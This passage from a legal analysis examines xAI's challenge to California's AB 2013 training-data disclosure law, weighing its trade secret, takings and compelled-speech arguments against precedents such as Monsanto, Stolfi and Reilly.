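xAI tied with the image generator Midjourney for last place. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had changed both the indicators and the list of companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. IBM's score suggests that a company can publish a great deal and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other companies and doesn't compete with Grok for the same customers. It's weak evidence about what disclosure would cost xAI.

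*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) offers two reasons why a law like AB 2013 might not raise such scores much. One is an "enforcement gap" between what a law requires and what anyone makes companies do. The other is an "impact gap," where disclosures don't change what developers do or what the public understands. The California notices are consistent with the first, since the companies left some questions unanswered and faced no visible consequences.

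### The trouble xAI's notice makes for its case

In a footnote to its January motion, xAI told the court that it had published a "high-level, limited disclosure" as a precaution. It said the disclosure revealed no trade secrets, but that there was a material risk California would find it insufficient. xAI argued that if the state could then force it to publish more, that would violate its rights.

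If the notice is sufficient, the law has required xAI to publish only twelve short paragraphs, which reveal none of its secrets, and xAI would have no taking to challenge. Its speech claim could survive, because the First Amendment can protect a company from having to say even a little, but xAI would struggle to show that the burden was serious. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, cites xAI's notice to argue that the burden is not excessive.

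If xAI's notice is insufficient, the dispute is about what else the company would have to publish, and some of that would not harm it. xAI could fill the most obvious gaps by stating that Grok was trained on text, images and video, some of it under copyright. It has since published the types of data in Europe, so it would be hard to argue that repeating them in California would reveal anything new.

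xAI needs the law to demand something more sensitive, such as the names of unusual sources. Its motion claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its cleaning methods. Yet the notice covers all three subjects in general terms, and by xAI's own account it gives away no secrets. This supports California's argument that a summary can address the topics without exposing anything valuable. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argued that it would be highly unusual for a notice as general as OpenAI's or Anthropic's to contain a trade secret, and xAI's is about as general as theirs.

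According to Popular AI, xAI went further in its September reply brief, arguing that even an incomplete description of its sources could let rivals work out which data to pursue. This argument is hard to reconcile with the footnote, unless xAI means a more specific description than the one it has already published.

xAI's two positions also carry a legal risk. To win this case, it benefits from reading AB 2013 broadly, as a law that demands detail. If California ever sued it over an inadequate notice, it would want to read the same words narrowly. The EU summaries make the broad reading a little harder to defend, since they show how much a company can publish without naming unusual sources. But xAI filed them months after Bernal's ruling, and appeals courts normally confine themselves to the evidence that the trial judge had.

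xAI does have a reasonable answer to all this, which is that it shouldn't have to guess. If it publishes too little, it risks penalties, and if it publishes too much, it can't take the information back. A precautionary notice reduces the first risk without removing it, because only California can say whether it will accept the notice.

### California has not said whether the notice is enough

The state had reasons not to say whether xAI's notice complied with the law. Approving the notice would have weakened xAI's claim that it faced any threat of enforcement, and might have ended the lawsuit, but it would also have shown every other developer that a few general paragraphs are enough. Rejecting it would have given xAI a definite threat of enforcement and probably a list of missing details to dispute.

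*XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reported xAI's complaint that the state's filing after the February hearing had not properly told the court and the company whether it planned any enforcement action. The state's refusal to rule out enforcement helped xAI only on standing. California's emphasis on high-level descriptions in the appeal is consistent with a notice like xAI's but doesn't commit the state to accepting one.

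There is still no public sign that California has enforced AB 2013 against anyone. At the end of November, Popular AI described enforcement over a missing or inadequate summary as only a possibility.

xAI's notice is out of date. xAI (2026) issued a new version of its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 June, without the data disclosure. The December version was still online, and Popular AI linked to it in November, but its list of models stops at Grok 4.1. xAI has since released Grok 4.5 and 4.6, and AB 2013 requires documentation before each new release or substantial modification reaches Californians. xAI could argue that its general paragraphs apply to every Grok model, but they don't give first-use dates for the newer ones. Unless xAI has posted another notice elsewhere, California could object to the missing dates without asking for any trade secrets.

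## Whether facts about training data are trade secrets

xAI could add a missing date to its notice without harming itself. The harder dispute is over details that the company says it can't publish without destroying a trade secret. If AB 2013 doesn't require any such details, xAI's taking claim fails.

California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act define a trade secret in almost the same way. Under both, information has to meet two conditions:

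1. It has actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it.
2. Its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

The federal definition also excludes anything a rival could readily find out by proper means, such as its own research. California's definition omits this exclusion, but someone accused of stealing a secret can still raise it as a defense. Neither law requires an invention, so price lists and recipes can both qualify.

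### Secret datasets and secret facts

A developer can keep secret a whole dataset, such as a private collection of lawyers' briefs, or only a fact about a dataset. For example, anyone can read the legal website Justia, but rivals may not know that a particular developer trained on it.

xAI's complaint blurred this distinction. It claimed that training datasets and their usage were "valuable precisely because they are not public," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). But AB 2013 doesn't make developers hand over their datasets, algorithms or source code, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) pointed out to the appeals court. xAI therefore needs to show that facts about its datasets are secrets in their own right. In its January motion, xAI claimed three kinds: the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods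 for cleaning and refining them. The complaint also covered the types of data xAI had selected and how its datasets further the purpose of its models, according to Goodwin (2026).

Facts about training data can be trade secrets. In *ABBA Rubber v. Seaquist* (1991), which xAI cites, a California appeals court considered the customer lists of a company that made rubber rollers. Anyone could telephone these businesses, but a competitor with the list would know which ones to call. A list of unusual data sources could similarly save a rival AI developer the work of finding them.

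xAI doesn't need to own its training material to have a trade secret, just as the roller company didn't need to own its customers. xAI's choice of sources only needs to be something that others don't know and would pay to learn. This also answers CAIDP's objection that xAI is claiming personal data and copyrighted material obtained from others as its own proprietary information.

Naming a public data source can hurt a developer more than mentioning a private one, partly because rivals can get the public data themselves. If our legal developer names Justia, a rival can start collecting the same pages that afternoon. A rival that hears of a private collection of briefs learns that briefs are worth having but still has to find some.

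### xAI's evidence

The motion relies on sworn statements from two witnesses. The Stanley declaration explains how developers use data and why rivals would want to know about xAI's data. The Barrett declaration mainly describes the company's security.

xAI's argument about value is that competitors would use what they learned about its sources, sizes and cleaning methods to fill gaps in their own training. The cleaning methods, for example, would show them which data xAI believes improves a model most.

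This argument is most convincing for data sources. The size of a dataset reveals much less, because a rival that learns xAI used 20 trillion tokens still doesn't know what was in them. A breakdown by subject would be more useful, and cleaning methods could be valuable, but AB 2013 asks for neither. Hattingh gives the example of a company that has invented a better rule for filtering data. It could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

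xAI concedes part of this. Its motion treats the topics of intellectual property, personal information and cleaning as a threat to its secrets only if California demands more than a yes or no.

The company also relies on a rule that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. A federal court in California applied the rule in *O2 Micro v. Monolithic Power Systems* (2006). xAI says competitors would value its decisions about how to mix public and non-public sources, and how to balance text, images and audio. That is plausible, because two developers with the same court opinions and briefs could get quite different models by using them in different proportions.

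AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose the proportions in which they mix their datasets. The rule that a combination can be a trade secret helps xAI show that it has a secret, but makes it harder to show that a summary would reveal it. If the value lies in the mixture, a developer can name several of the datasets and keep most of that value.

xAI's evidence on secrecy is much more specific. According to the Barrett declaration, employees sign confidentiality provisions, and the company stores its datasets in locations known only to people who need them. Access depends on an employee's role and ends when a project no longer requires it. xAI also uses security alerts and runs exercises that simulate breaches. Courts have accepted similar measures as reasonable, and this part of the definition is unlikely to be xAI's problem. Still, a company can guard a database carefully without a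 one-line description of it being worth anything to a rival.

### Protective orders in copyright cases

xAI also argues that courts have already recognized the value of this information. Its main example is *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit by authors, in which a 2024 order restricted how the authors' side could inspect OpenAI's training data. It also cites *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a case brought by artists, where a judge wrote in 2025 that disclosing training data "raises serious competitive concerns."

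These orders are weaker support than xAI suggests. A federal court can issue a protective order for any confidential commercial information, whether or not it is a trade secret, and the two sides often agree on the terms. The orders also protected the data itself, and a judge who bars a plaintiff from taking copies of OpenAI's training files hasn't decided that a general description such as "books and websites" is a secret. The orders do show that judges take the competitive risk seriously and can meet a legitimate need for information without making it public.

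### Three levels of detail

xAI's own example of legal data makes it possible to test the claim. Besides Justia, xAI gave the court the example of the Government Publishing Office, which publishes federal documents. Our developer could describe such sources in at least three ways. The quantities in the last row are invented.

| Description | What a rival learns | Value from secrecy | Does AB 2013 require it? |
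|---|---|---|---|
| "Public internet data" | Almost nothing, since nearly every developer uses it | None | Yes, at least this much |
| "Legal websites" | The developer collected legal material deliberately | Usually very little | Arguably |
| "Justia, 2 billion tokens; Government Publishing Office, 5 billion tokens" | Which sites to copy, and how much of each to use | Plausible, if the sites are unusual | Not the quantity for each site; the names are open to dispute |

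The middle description usually reveals little because rivals can guess it. A model that answers legal questions well, for example, was presumably trained on legal texts. The exception is when the category is surprising. Suppose the developer discovered that training on insurance claim files made its model much better at interpreting contracts. Disclosing the category "insurance claim files" would reveal that discovery, even if the developer named no companies and gave no quantities. An example of this kind would probably be the best xAI could find, but it has not offered one.

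Names and quantities are more likely to be valuable, but xAI's example, Justia, is not ideal. The site is a well-known free source of American law, and a competitor building a legal model would probably think of it without help. Under the federal definition, a source that a rival could readily identify would not qualify as a trade secret.

It is less clear which of these descriptions AB 2013 requires. xAI can point to the words "sources or owners of the datasets." An owner is usually a particular person or company, which suggests that developers should give names. But those words describe an item in a "high-level summary," and Popular AI notes that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. Courts also generally prefer a reading of a law that avoids a constitutional problem, so if naming an unusual source would take a developer's property, that is a reason to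 read the law as accepting a category.

xAI has not committed itself to the stricter reading either. In its vagueness argument, it says the law doesn't explain whether "dataset" means each collection a developer retrieves or a broad category such as public information on the internet. If the broad category is enough, our developer can stop at the first row of the table and keep everything that might be valuable.

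### Judge Bernal's answer

Bernal acknowledged that datasets play an important role in AI development and wrote that, "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). But he found that xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" prevented him from ruling in its favor at that stage.

The Ninth Circuit requires companies in trade secret cases to identify their secrets with "sufficient particularity," meaning precisely enough to separate them from what people in the field already know. In *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020), a dispute over software for stockbrokers, the court explained that catchall phrases and broad categories are not enough, because the other side can't tell from them what it has to rebut. "Sources," "sizes" and "cleaning methods" are categories that don't identify any particular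 source, size or method.

According to PPC Land (2026), xAI's complaint conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" but argued that the differences matter. Bernal found that xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or cleaned in a distinctive way. The legal example in the motion has the same weakness, because it describes what "some" developers may do without indicating whether xAI does it.

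Trade secret law doesn't require uniqueness. Two companies can each keep the same valuable technique secret without knowing about the other. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court said that a trade secret doesn't need the kind of novelty that a patent does, but that some minimal novelty is implied because people usually already know whatever lacks it. Bernal's questions were still a reasonable way to test for value. If xAI used the same sources as everyone else, its competitors would find few sources to add to their own.

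In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that federal law doesn't require a company to identify its trade secrets with particularity before discovery, the stage when the two sides exchange evidence. Courts usually decide later whether it has done so. That helps xAI keep its claim alive, but it doesn't help much with a preliminary injunction, because xAI would have to show early in the case that it is likely to win, and what secrets its claim rests on.

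Bernal found only that the claim was unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled," as quoted by Nathan and colleagues. xAI could plead it again with more facts.

### The argument on appeal

xAI's public statements became bolder after the ruling. Three weeks later, it supported a drug industry group that was asking the Supreme Court to review an Oregon law on drug prices. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), the company wrote that its "unique combination of training data" helps its models stand out, and called its training process the "secret sauce." It put its training data alongside Coca-Cola's formula. This is closer to the allegation that Bernal had looked for, but a statement in another case is not evidence in this one, and xAI still didn't describe anything unique about the combination.

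On appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources would help rivals. California answers that the company hasn't identified a specific secret at risk. The state had told Bernal in February that the law doesn't require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

xAI is right that partial information can be valuable. Its best precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose the ingredients of each brand. An ingredient list is not a complete recipe, but it can make the recipe much easier to work out. The Massachusetts law demanded a great deal, however. Companies had to identify the additives in each brand and rank them by quantity. That resembles the last row of the table more than the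 first.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The comparison fits xAI's own example of Coca-Cola well, since the can lists "natural flavors" and the formula is still secret. Whether developers can likewise comply with AB 2013 without revealing their secrets depends on whether California would accept an equally general phrase from them.

Hattingh argues that clues to an underlying secret are not enough to support xAI's most ambitious theory, that California is appropriating its property outright. xAI would have to show a more direct connection between the topics the law covers and its secrets. It could try to avoid this objection by claiming that the clue is itself a trade secret, as a customer's name can be, but it would then have to identify the clue, which raises the problem of particularity again.

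### Proving a secret without revealing it

xAI's vagueness about its own data has an obvious explanation. If it had told the court in a public filing that an obscure website made Grok better at law, every competitor could have read the filing. Hattingh acknowledges that outsiders can't easily judge the value of information that remains undisclosed. He thinks it reasonable to assume that xAI has some genuinely valuable secrets about training data, but doubts that a high-level summary would expose them.

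Courts deal with this problem regularly, because every company that sues over a stolen trade secret faces it. The company usually files the sensitive part under seal, so the judge can read it but the public sees only a version with the secrets blacked out. The other side's lawyers can normally read the sealed part too, under a protective order that bars them from sharing it.

In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016), which also involved a request for a preliminary injunction, the Ninth Circuit required "compelling reasons" to seal documents that bear on the merits of a case. Protecting a trade secret is a standard example of such a reason. xAI's opponent is a state government rather than a competing AI company, so disclosure to its lawyers would carry less commercial risk than in most trade secret cases.

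xAI could therefore have identified one or two unusual sources in a sealed declaration. It could have explained how it found them, what they cost and why it believed that its rivals didn't have them. It could even have measured their value by training a small model with and without the data and comparing the results. Nothing in the trade secret argument of its January motion refers to a sealed exhibit.

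xAI may have had good reasons for this choice, since it might not have wanted to risk a leak, or might have thought that general evidence about the industry would be enough. It can still offer sealed evidence if the case returns to Bernal, but that would establish only that xAI has a secret. The company would also have to persuade him that AB 2013 requires it to publish the name of the source, when a phrase like "public internet data" might satisfy the law.

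## Whether forced disclosure takes property

Even if xAI told Bernal, under seal, about an obscure website that makes Grok better at law, and he read AB 2013 as requiring the company to name it, California might not owe xAI anything. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation," but a law can make property less valuable without taking it.

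xAI's argument has four premises, and each faces an objection:

1. A trade secret is property. The Supreme Court agrees, but only if the information really is a trade secret, and xAI has yet to identify one.
2. Publishing a trade secret destroys it. However, xAI would keep its datasets and every secret that it could leave out of a summary.
3. AB 2013 compels publication. California replies that a high-level summary doesn't have to contain secrets.
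4. California offers no compensation. AB 2013 doesn't mention payment, but owners can sue for it under the state's constitution.

Even if all four premises are true, xAI would have to show that forcing a company to publish its own information counts as taking it, rather than as regulating the company's business.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

The Supreme Court has considered an alleged taking of trade secrets only once, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the federal government before selling them. Each application included the product's formula and data on its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing its data. It sued after Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish much of this material and use it when reviewing competitors' applications.

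The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

| Period of submission | What the law provided | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | No rule on disclosure | No |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, which the EPA then had to keep confidential | Yes |
| After the 1978 amendments | The EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data, even if it was secret | No |

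Monsanto's reasonable expectations differed between the periods, though its data might have been just as valuable in each. In the middle period it relied on an explicit promise of secrecy. After 1978 it knew that the EPA might publish its data, but it applied anyway because it wanted to sell pesticides. The Court considered this a voluntary exchange, since a company that valued its secrets more than its American sales could choose to sell only abroad.

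The Court's holding on the years before 1972 is a problem for xAI. No rule authorized disclosure then, but the government had not promised secrecy either, and pesticides had long attracted public concern and regulation. The Court therefore held that Monsanto should have anticipated disclosure.

### Per se and regulatory takings

Some government actions are automatically takings, or takings "per se." In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a California regulation that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The growers kept their land and could still farm it, but the Court held that California had appropriated their right to keep people out, which was a per se taking no matter how little it cost them.

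Courts treat most other restrictions on property as possible regulatory takings and judge them by a balancing test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), under which owners usually lose. New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court considered the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, the economic impact of the restriction and the character of the government's action, and found no taking.

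xAI argues for a per se taking first. Its motion quotes *Monsanto*, where the Court wrote that the right to exclude others is "central to the very definition" of a trade secret. The comparison with *Cedar Point* is reasonable, and in one respect xAI's position is worse than the growers', since organizers leave after three hours and a rival can't forget what it has read.

But the Court in *Monsanto* applied the *Penn Central* balancing factors. xAI told the Supreme Court in March that it did so because courts at the time analyzed every takings claim that way. This is incorrect, because two years earlier, in *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Court had applied a per se rule to cable television equipment on a New York apartment building. It could have considered a similar rule for Monsanto's secrets but used the balancing test.

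Another per se rule covers regulations that eliminate all economically beneficial use of property. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, calls it the "total wipeout rule." The rule comes from a case about beachfront land, and judges disagree about whether it also applies to trade secrets.

### Cigarette ingredients and drug prices

Two federal appeals courts have ruled on state disclosure laws that threatened trade secrets, and they reached opposite results.

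The Massachusetts law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists if it found that publication might reduce risks to public health. The First Circuit struck the disclosure requirement down. According to Musser, no other court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One thought publication was a per se taking because it destroyed the companies' property. The other would have limited that per se rule to land, but found a taking under *Penn Central*. *Reilly* is a useful example for xAI, but no majority adopted xAI's per se theory, and the decision doesn't bind courts in California.

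The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal district courts in California, took a different view of an Oregon law in August 2025. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Judges Koh and Bea disagreed about free speech but agreed that the takings claim failed. The law covers prescription drugs that cost at least $100 a month and whose price has risen by at least 10 percent in a year. Manufacturers must report their costs, revenue and profits on each drug, and the factors behind the increase. A state agency posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure.

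PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, argued that any use of this public-interest exception would take its members' property. The agency had never used the exception, although PhRMA counted more than 10,500 trade secrets that manufacturers had claimed by December 2023. A district judge ruled for PhRMA, but the Ninth Circuit reversed.

Koh, writing for the court, declined to apply the wipeout rule. She doubted that it extended beyond land, and noted that some secrets might keep part of their value after disclosure. Under *Penn Central*, she found that manufacturers couldn't reasonably expect strict confidentiality in every case, because governments had regulated drugs for more than a century and Oregon's trade secret law had included a public-interest exception since 1987. Like Monsanto after 1978, the manufacturers knew the terms and could stop selling in Oregon if they objected.

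| | Massachusetts | Oregon | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Additives in each brand, ranked by quantity | Costs, profits and reasons for price increases | High-level summary of datasets |
| Who publishes it | The state | The state | The developer |
| Protection for secrets | Publication only if it might reduce health risks | Secret unless the public interest requires disclosure | None stated |
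| Takings claim | Succeeded | Failed | No final ruling |

Of the three laws, AB 2013 asks for the most general information but protects secrets the least, and xAI relies on that weaker protection. Oregon's agency has to decide whether the public needs to know a particular secret, while AB 2013 has no such step.

xAI can distinguish *Stolfi* in other ways too. PhRMA brought a facial challenge, so it had to show that every disclosure under the exception would be a taking, whereas xAI's claim concerns only its own data. PhRMA also didn't argue that Oregon had physically taken anything, so the court had no need to decide whether *Cedar Point* covers a right to exclude people from information. But Koh's first reason for treating the case as a regulatory taking was that the Supreme Court had done so in *Monsanto*, and that reason applies equally to xAI.

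### What has happened to Stolfi since

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025. In February 2026 PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to review it, under the name *PhRMA v. O'Day* because Oregon had a new official in charge. PhRMA (2026) asked, among other things, whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack a reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret.

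Oregon initially waived its right to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court requested a response on 30 March, four days after xAI filed its brief supporting PhRMA, according to the docket of *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026). On 22 June the Court also asked the federal government for its views. Morgan (2026) writes in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that the Court does this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term. Morgan, a lawyer at the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, took the request as a sign that the justices were considering hearing the case. Georgetown Law's online litigation record, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, lists the petition as pending.

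A win for PhRMA on that question would weaken one of California's arguments against xAI. xAI could still win if Oregon prevails, because generative AI has no comparable history of regulation.

### What xAI could expect in 2023

In its motion, xAI says that it began developing models in March and April 2023 and expected state and federal law to protect its trade secrets. Irwin introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, after the release of Grok-1. xAI calls the law retroactive because of its 2022 cutoff. The early cutoff matters less for xAI because the company released nothing before November 2023, but it did collect its earliest data without any notice of the bill.

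California replied that, although generative AI is new, xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny." Musk's signature on a March 2023 open letter calling for new regulators dedicated to AI gives this some support. But a company can expect regulation without expecting to have to publish its data sources. If the general prospect of regulation were enough to defeat a reasonable expectation of secrecy, hardly any company in a new industry could keep one.

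xAI also attacks the reasoning in *Stolfi*, pointing out that Monsanto won on some of its data even though pesticides were heavily regulated. That is true, but Monsanto won on the data it had submitted under an explicit promise of secrecy. California made xAI no such promise. The trade secret laws that xAI relied on mainly protect owners against theft and misuse, and the Court held in *Monsanto* that even a federal law against leaks by government employees didn't guarantee confidentiality.

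xAI's position in 2023 therefore looks most like Monsanto's before 1972, when the law didn't address disclosure. There are two differences in xAI's favor. AI didn't have decades of regulation behind it, and Monsanto had already handed its files to the government, while xAI had kept its own in secure storage.

The claim is weaker for later models. Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 that July, so the company knew the terms and could have kept those models out of California. xAI would say this was no real choice. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that raisin growers had voluntarily given up part of their crop in exchange for being allowed to sell the rest. Koh thought drug companies were closer to Monsanto than to the raisin growers, largely because they sell in a highly regulated market.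 A chatbot developer needs no license from California, so xAI has a better argument than PhRMA did that the state is offering it nothing in return.

Because of the timing, xAI may have its best legal argument for the data behind Grok-1, where its expectations were strongest. That data is also the most likely to have lost its competitive value, though the company could still show that it uses some of the same unusual sources today.

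### Economic impact and the character of the law

The economic impact depends on what counts as the property. If the property is the fact that xAI uses a certain website, publishing that fact destroys all its value. If it is the dataset, xAI loses much less, because it can still train on the data. *Monsanto* favors xAI on this point. The Court held that a secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors, and that Monsanto's ability to keep using its data after disclosure was irrelevant.

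But xAI still has to show that it would lose an advantage. Koh wrote in *Stolfi* that the impact would probably vary with the secret and with how much the state disclosed. xAI has not publicly estimated how much it would lose by naming a particular source.

The character of the government's action is harder to assess. xAI argues that AB 2013 works like a transfer of property to its competitors, since ordinary consumers can't do much with facts about datasets. But California isn't taking the information for its own use, and the law applies to all developers, so xAI can read OpenAI's and Google's summaries too. Courts have long been more willing to accept a burden when those who bear it get a similar benefit in return. A company with unusually good secrets would still lose more than it gained, which is another reason xAI needs evidence about its own secrets.

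xAI has a respectable argument about secrets from before 2024, if it can prove they exist and that AB 2013 covers them. Its argument about everything it developed after the law passed is much weaker. xAI has also reserved the right to ask the Supreme Court to overrule *Penn Central*, which suggests that it doubts it would win under that test.

### Blocking the law or paying for the secret

Even if xAI proves a taking, it might not get an injunction. The Fifth Amendment allows California to take property for public use but requires the state to pay for it. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the company couldn't block the EPA from using or disclosing its data when it could sue the government for compensation afterward. The Court repeated in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that injunctions are generally unavailable if owners have an adequate way to obtain compensation.

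xAI responds that AB 2013 provides no way to pay it. But the payment doesn't have to come from the same statute. California's constitution requires compensation when the state takes private property, and owners can sue for it in what lawyers call an inverse condemnation case. The property doesn't have to be land. In *City of Oakland v. Oakland Raiders* (1982), the California Supreme Court held that a city's power to take property and pay for it could extend to a football franchise. A claim for a lost data source would still be unusual, and xAI would probably have to bring it in state court, because the Eleventh Amendment generally protects states from such claims in federal court.

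Musser says *Reilly* came out as it did because the Massachusetts law had no mechanism for compensation. That helps xAI, although the First Circuit decided the case 17 years before *Knick*. xAI also cites *PhRMA v. Williams* (2023), in which the Eighth Circuit let drug companies seek an injunction against a Minnesota law that made them give away insulin. Suing for compensation was inadequate there because the companies would have had to sue repeatedly. Under AB 2013, one lawsuit could cover the loss of a particular secret, since a developer can lose it only once, even though the law requires new documentation with each release.

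A better argument for xAI might be that nobody could accurately price the loss, since it is hard to say how much the name of a website is worth to OpenAI. But courts do put values on stolen trade secrets, and in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court accepted a system in which arbitrators decided what competitors owed for using a company's data.

PhRMA avoided the problem by dropping its request for an injunction. It asked only for a declaration that Oregon must pay whenever it publishes a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit held that PhRMA could seek a declaration because it would bind the state in later suits for compensation. xAI also asked for a declaration in its complaint, but that doesn't help it in the current appeal, which is about a preliminary injunction.

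xAI has one argument that would make compensation beside the point. It says that AB 2013 mainly benefits its competitors and therefore doesn't take property for "public use" at all. The government can't take property for a purely private purpose even if it pays. But Monsanto's competitors also benefited from its data, and the Supreme Court still found a public use, partly because sharing the data avoided duplicate research and helped new products reach the market. California can add that anyone can read a training data summary.

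The takings claim is therefore poorly suited to the relief xAI wants now. Its speech claim doesn't have the same problem, because California can't make a First Amendment violation lawful by paying compensation.

### The March order and the appeal

Bernal's order addressed these questions only briefly. Because xAI hadn't shown him a trade secret, he didn't need to decide whether any taking would be per se or regulatory, or whether the company's expectations in 2023 were reasonable.

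The reported arguments on appeal also concentrate on whether AB 2013 threatens a secret at all. xAI sets out its objections to *Stolfi* more fully in its Supreme Court brief supporting PhRMA. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit could affirm Bernal's order by agreeing that xAI hasn't identified a secret, without deciding whether forced disclosure takes property. If the panel does reach that question, it has to follow *Stolfi* unless the Supreme Court or a larger Ninth Circuit panel changes the law first.

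## Whether the summary is commercial speech

xAI doesn't need a trade secret to bring its speech claim. The First Amendment can protect a company from having to publish even a dull and widely known fact, because speakers have a right to choose what they leave out. How strong that protection is here depends mainly on one classification. If a training data summary is commercial speech, California has a reasonable chance of defending AB 2013. If it isn't, the law will probably fall.

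### Why a duty to state facts is compelled speech

The most famous compelled speech cases are about beliefs. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools couldn't make children salute the flag. A list of facts about datasets seems very different from an expression of belief.

But in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court declined to treat compelled statements of fact differently from compelled statements of opinion. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of the money they had raised over the past year had gone to charity. The figure was true, and many donors would have wanted it. The Court reasoned that making people say something they would otherwise omit changes the content of their speech, whether the addition is an opinion or a fact. It gave the example of a law requiring anyone who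 speaks in favor of a government project to begin by stating the average cost overruns of similar projects. Listeners might find that useful, but it would clearly burden the speaker.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court applied the same reasoning to a California law about clinics for pregnant women. Licensed clinics had to give patients a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, although some of the clinics existed to discourage abortion. The Court found that the notice failed even an intermediate test, so it didn't need to apply a stricter one, though xAI cites the case as one in which the law triggered strict scrutiny. The Court also wrote that it was not questioning "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products," which is how California's supporters describe the training data summary.

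A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. For example, a city's ban on political signs in its parks is content-based. If the city bans only signs that criticize the mayor, the rule is also viewpoint-based, which is harder to defend because the city has taken a side. AB 2013 is content-based in the ordinary sense because it lists the topics a developer has to write about. Almost every disclosure law is content-based in this sense, including the one that requires calorie counts on cereal boxes.

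Labeling requirements for products such as cereal survive because commercial speech gets less constitutional protection. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that make a company address the public directly, so the state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the required statement is commercial speech, courts apply an intermediate test or an even more lenient one. This classification can decide a case. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), where the court held that statements required by an earlier California law weren't commercial speech, Judge Milan Smith noted that the state didn't argue that the law could pass strict scrutiny.

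Smith's opinion also affects xAI's request for an injunction. He wrote that serious First Amendment questions alone are enough to tip the balance of hardships sharply toward the challenger. *Cottrell*, the Ninth Circuit's alternative route to an injunction, requires the balance to tip that way. If xAI can raise such questions, this requirement becomes much easier to meet for its speech claim than for its takings claim.

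### Two definitions of commercial speech

In the narrow sense, commercial speech "does no more than propose a commercial transaction." An advertisement offering our developer's legal model for $20 a month would qualify. In closer cases, courts consider whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. These factors come from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), in which a contraceptive manufacturer wanted to mail pamphlets that mixed promotion with health information.

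A training data summary clearly meets only the second criterion. It describes a product, but it isn't an advertisement, and xAI publishes it because the law requires it. If the narrow definition were the only test, xAI would probably win the dispute over whether the summary is commercial speech.

The Ninth Circuit also uses a wider definition, which covers information for people who are making or considering a transaction. It has treated these required disclosures as commercial speech:

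- San Francisco landlords had to give tenants contact details for tenants' rights groups before negotiating to buy them out.
- Phone shops in Berkeley had to tell customers about federal guidelines on exposure to radio waves.

Neither statement proposes a sale, and a landlord or shopkeeper might well prefer to leave it out.

The court has worded this definition in two ways. Smith wrote in *X Corp.* that such speech "communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction." A year later, in *Stolfi*, the court referred instead to information about such transactions, and Bernal quoted that version. The first wording seems to favor xAI, because the date on which a developer first used a dataset isn't a term of a Grok subscription. But guidelines on radio waves aren't a term of a phone purchase either, and Smith himself gave retail product warnings as an example, so he must have meant something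 broader than the terms of a contract.

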